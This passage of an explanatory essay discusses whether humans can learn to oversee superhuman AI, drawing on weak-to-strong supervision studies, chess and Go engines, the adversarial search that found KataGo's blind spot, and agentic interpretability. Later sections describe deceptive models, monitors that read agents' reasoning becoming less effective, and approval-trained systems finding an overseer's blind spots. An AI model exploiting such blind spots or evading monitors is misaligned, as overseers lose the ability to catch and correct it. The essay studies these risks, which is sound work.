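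The OLMo2 students still scored far below what they achieved with correct answers. By Burns and colleagues' formula, which measures progress from the teacher's score, the largest student recovered 50% of the gap with the filter and 38% without it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 76% and 70% because they measure progress from zero.

The filter identifies which of the weak teacher's judgements to trust. A human overseer needs the same skill, because ten reliable opinions are much more useful than a hundred when he can't tell which are right. But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, and filters of this kind worked less well when the researchers applied them to a different type of task.

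The weak teacher did not become better at recognising the student's mistakes in either study. The researchers needed the correct answers to know that the students had improved. Burns and colleagues also warn that future systems may imitate human errors more easily than the students in their study imitated a small model's errors.

### A test of error detection

None of these experiments taught judges about a stronger system and then measured whether they caught more of its mistakes by reasoning about individual decisions. Chess would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could show players a series of moves, tell them that a strong engine chose them all, and ask them to accept or question each one. Half the moves would be sound, and the other half would be real mistakes that Leela's network makes without search, such as declining a winning sacrifice.

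One group would first study the network's strengths, another would study examples of its mistakes, and a third would spend the same time on ordinary puzzles. The researchers would measure h and f separately, so that a group could not succeed by questioning every move. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in h from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 judgements of faulty moves per group, or 17 players with ten faulty moves each. They would need more if some players were much better judges than others.

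If the lessons on strengths raised h relative to f, the attempts to teach AlphaZero's concepts would be directly relevant to oversight. If only the lessons on mistakes did, researchers who care about oversight should probably put more effort into searches like the one that exposed KataGo's weaknesses.

### Why the lessons might carry over

People have learned something about both the strengths and the weaknesses of superhuman engines. The four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions, although the evidence is thin, and Pelrine learned from game records how to beat KataGo. A language model might be a much better teacher because it can answer questions, which neither AlphaZero nor the adversary could do.

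*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that large language models (LLMs) actively help people understand them. The model would keep track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and adapt its explanations over a long conversation.

In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", designs puzzles just beyond what he can solve alone, and answers his questions as he works through them. The grandmasters had only a fixed set of puzzles and had to guess what connected them. Interactive teaching could remove that obstacle.

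Kim and colleagues concede that such teaching would be hard to evaluate, because the pupil's replies are part of the method, so every conversation is different. This is less of a problem in chess, where pupils can have very different conversations and still take the same test afterwards.

A new word for a machine's concept could also help the overseer ask about it. Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a two-way communication problem, in which people need to refer to machine concepts and teach machines human concepts. They want words general enough to reuse but precise enough to be informative.

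In the KataGo case, the name "cyclic groups" let people warn each other, collect examples and ask whether a new network had the same flaw. But they chose the name after finding the problem. A vocabulary drawn from the system's own concepts might have no word for a distinction that the system fails to make.

### Why they might not

Games have fixed rules and a result, and the search for KataGo's flaw depended on both. The adversary played each game until one side won, so nobody had to define a mistake in advance. Burns and colleagues give the example of a system that writes a million lines of complicated code. That task has no final score to show whether all of the code does what the user wanted.

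People can check parts of such work, for example by running the code on test cases, and can search for failures there. But a search finds whatever the scoring rewards. Even in Go, the first adversary's wins depended on the rules for computer play, under which a few of its stones kept a large territory from counting for KataGo. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. In work without agreed rules, people might never agree on which failures are real.

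Another difference is that engines don't try to mislead the people who study them. AlphaZero's evaluation of a position is the same whoever reads it. Kim and colleagues accept that a teaching model may be the wrong tool if it is deceptive, and that inspecting its internals may suit high-stakes uses better. The need for such inspection is growing. Monitors catch misbehaving AI agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch these agents are weakening.

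Kim and colleagues also suggest that researchers change a model's activations while it explains itself, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence that the researchers can see. The idea is appealing but untested, and an honest model might also contradict itself because it has no access to the reasons for its own behaviour. Chess would be a good place to find out how often this happens. Researchers could weaken the representation of a threat in the Leela network that Bhaskar's group connected to a language model, and see whether the explanation changes to match.

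In the KataGo experiment, the weak program found the strong one's blind spot because it could play against a frozen copy as often as it needed. A system that learns from a person's approval also gets many attempts against much the same judge. It might find that person's blind spots in the same way, even if nobody meant to build a deceptive system.

Finally, the players who learned from AlphaZero were among the best in the world, and they had hours to study a few positions. Most overseers will know less about their field than a grandmaster knows about chess, and they may have to decide quickly. The beginner in Deception Chess lost his queen partly because he was running out of time.

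However, a system's errors may be easier to learn about than its strengths. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against the ring. Finding the flaw took a large automated search and working out the plan took an expert, but a beginner can learn to watch their own rings.
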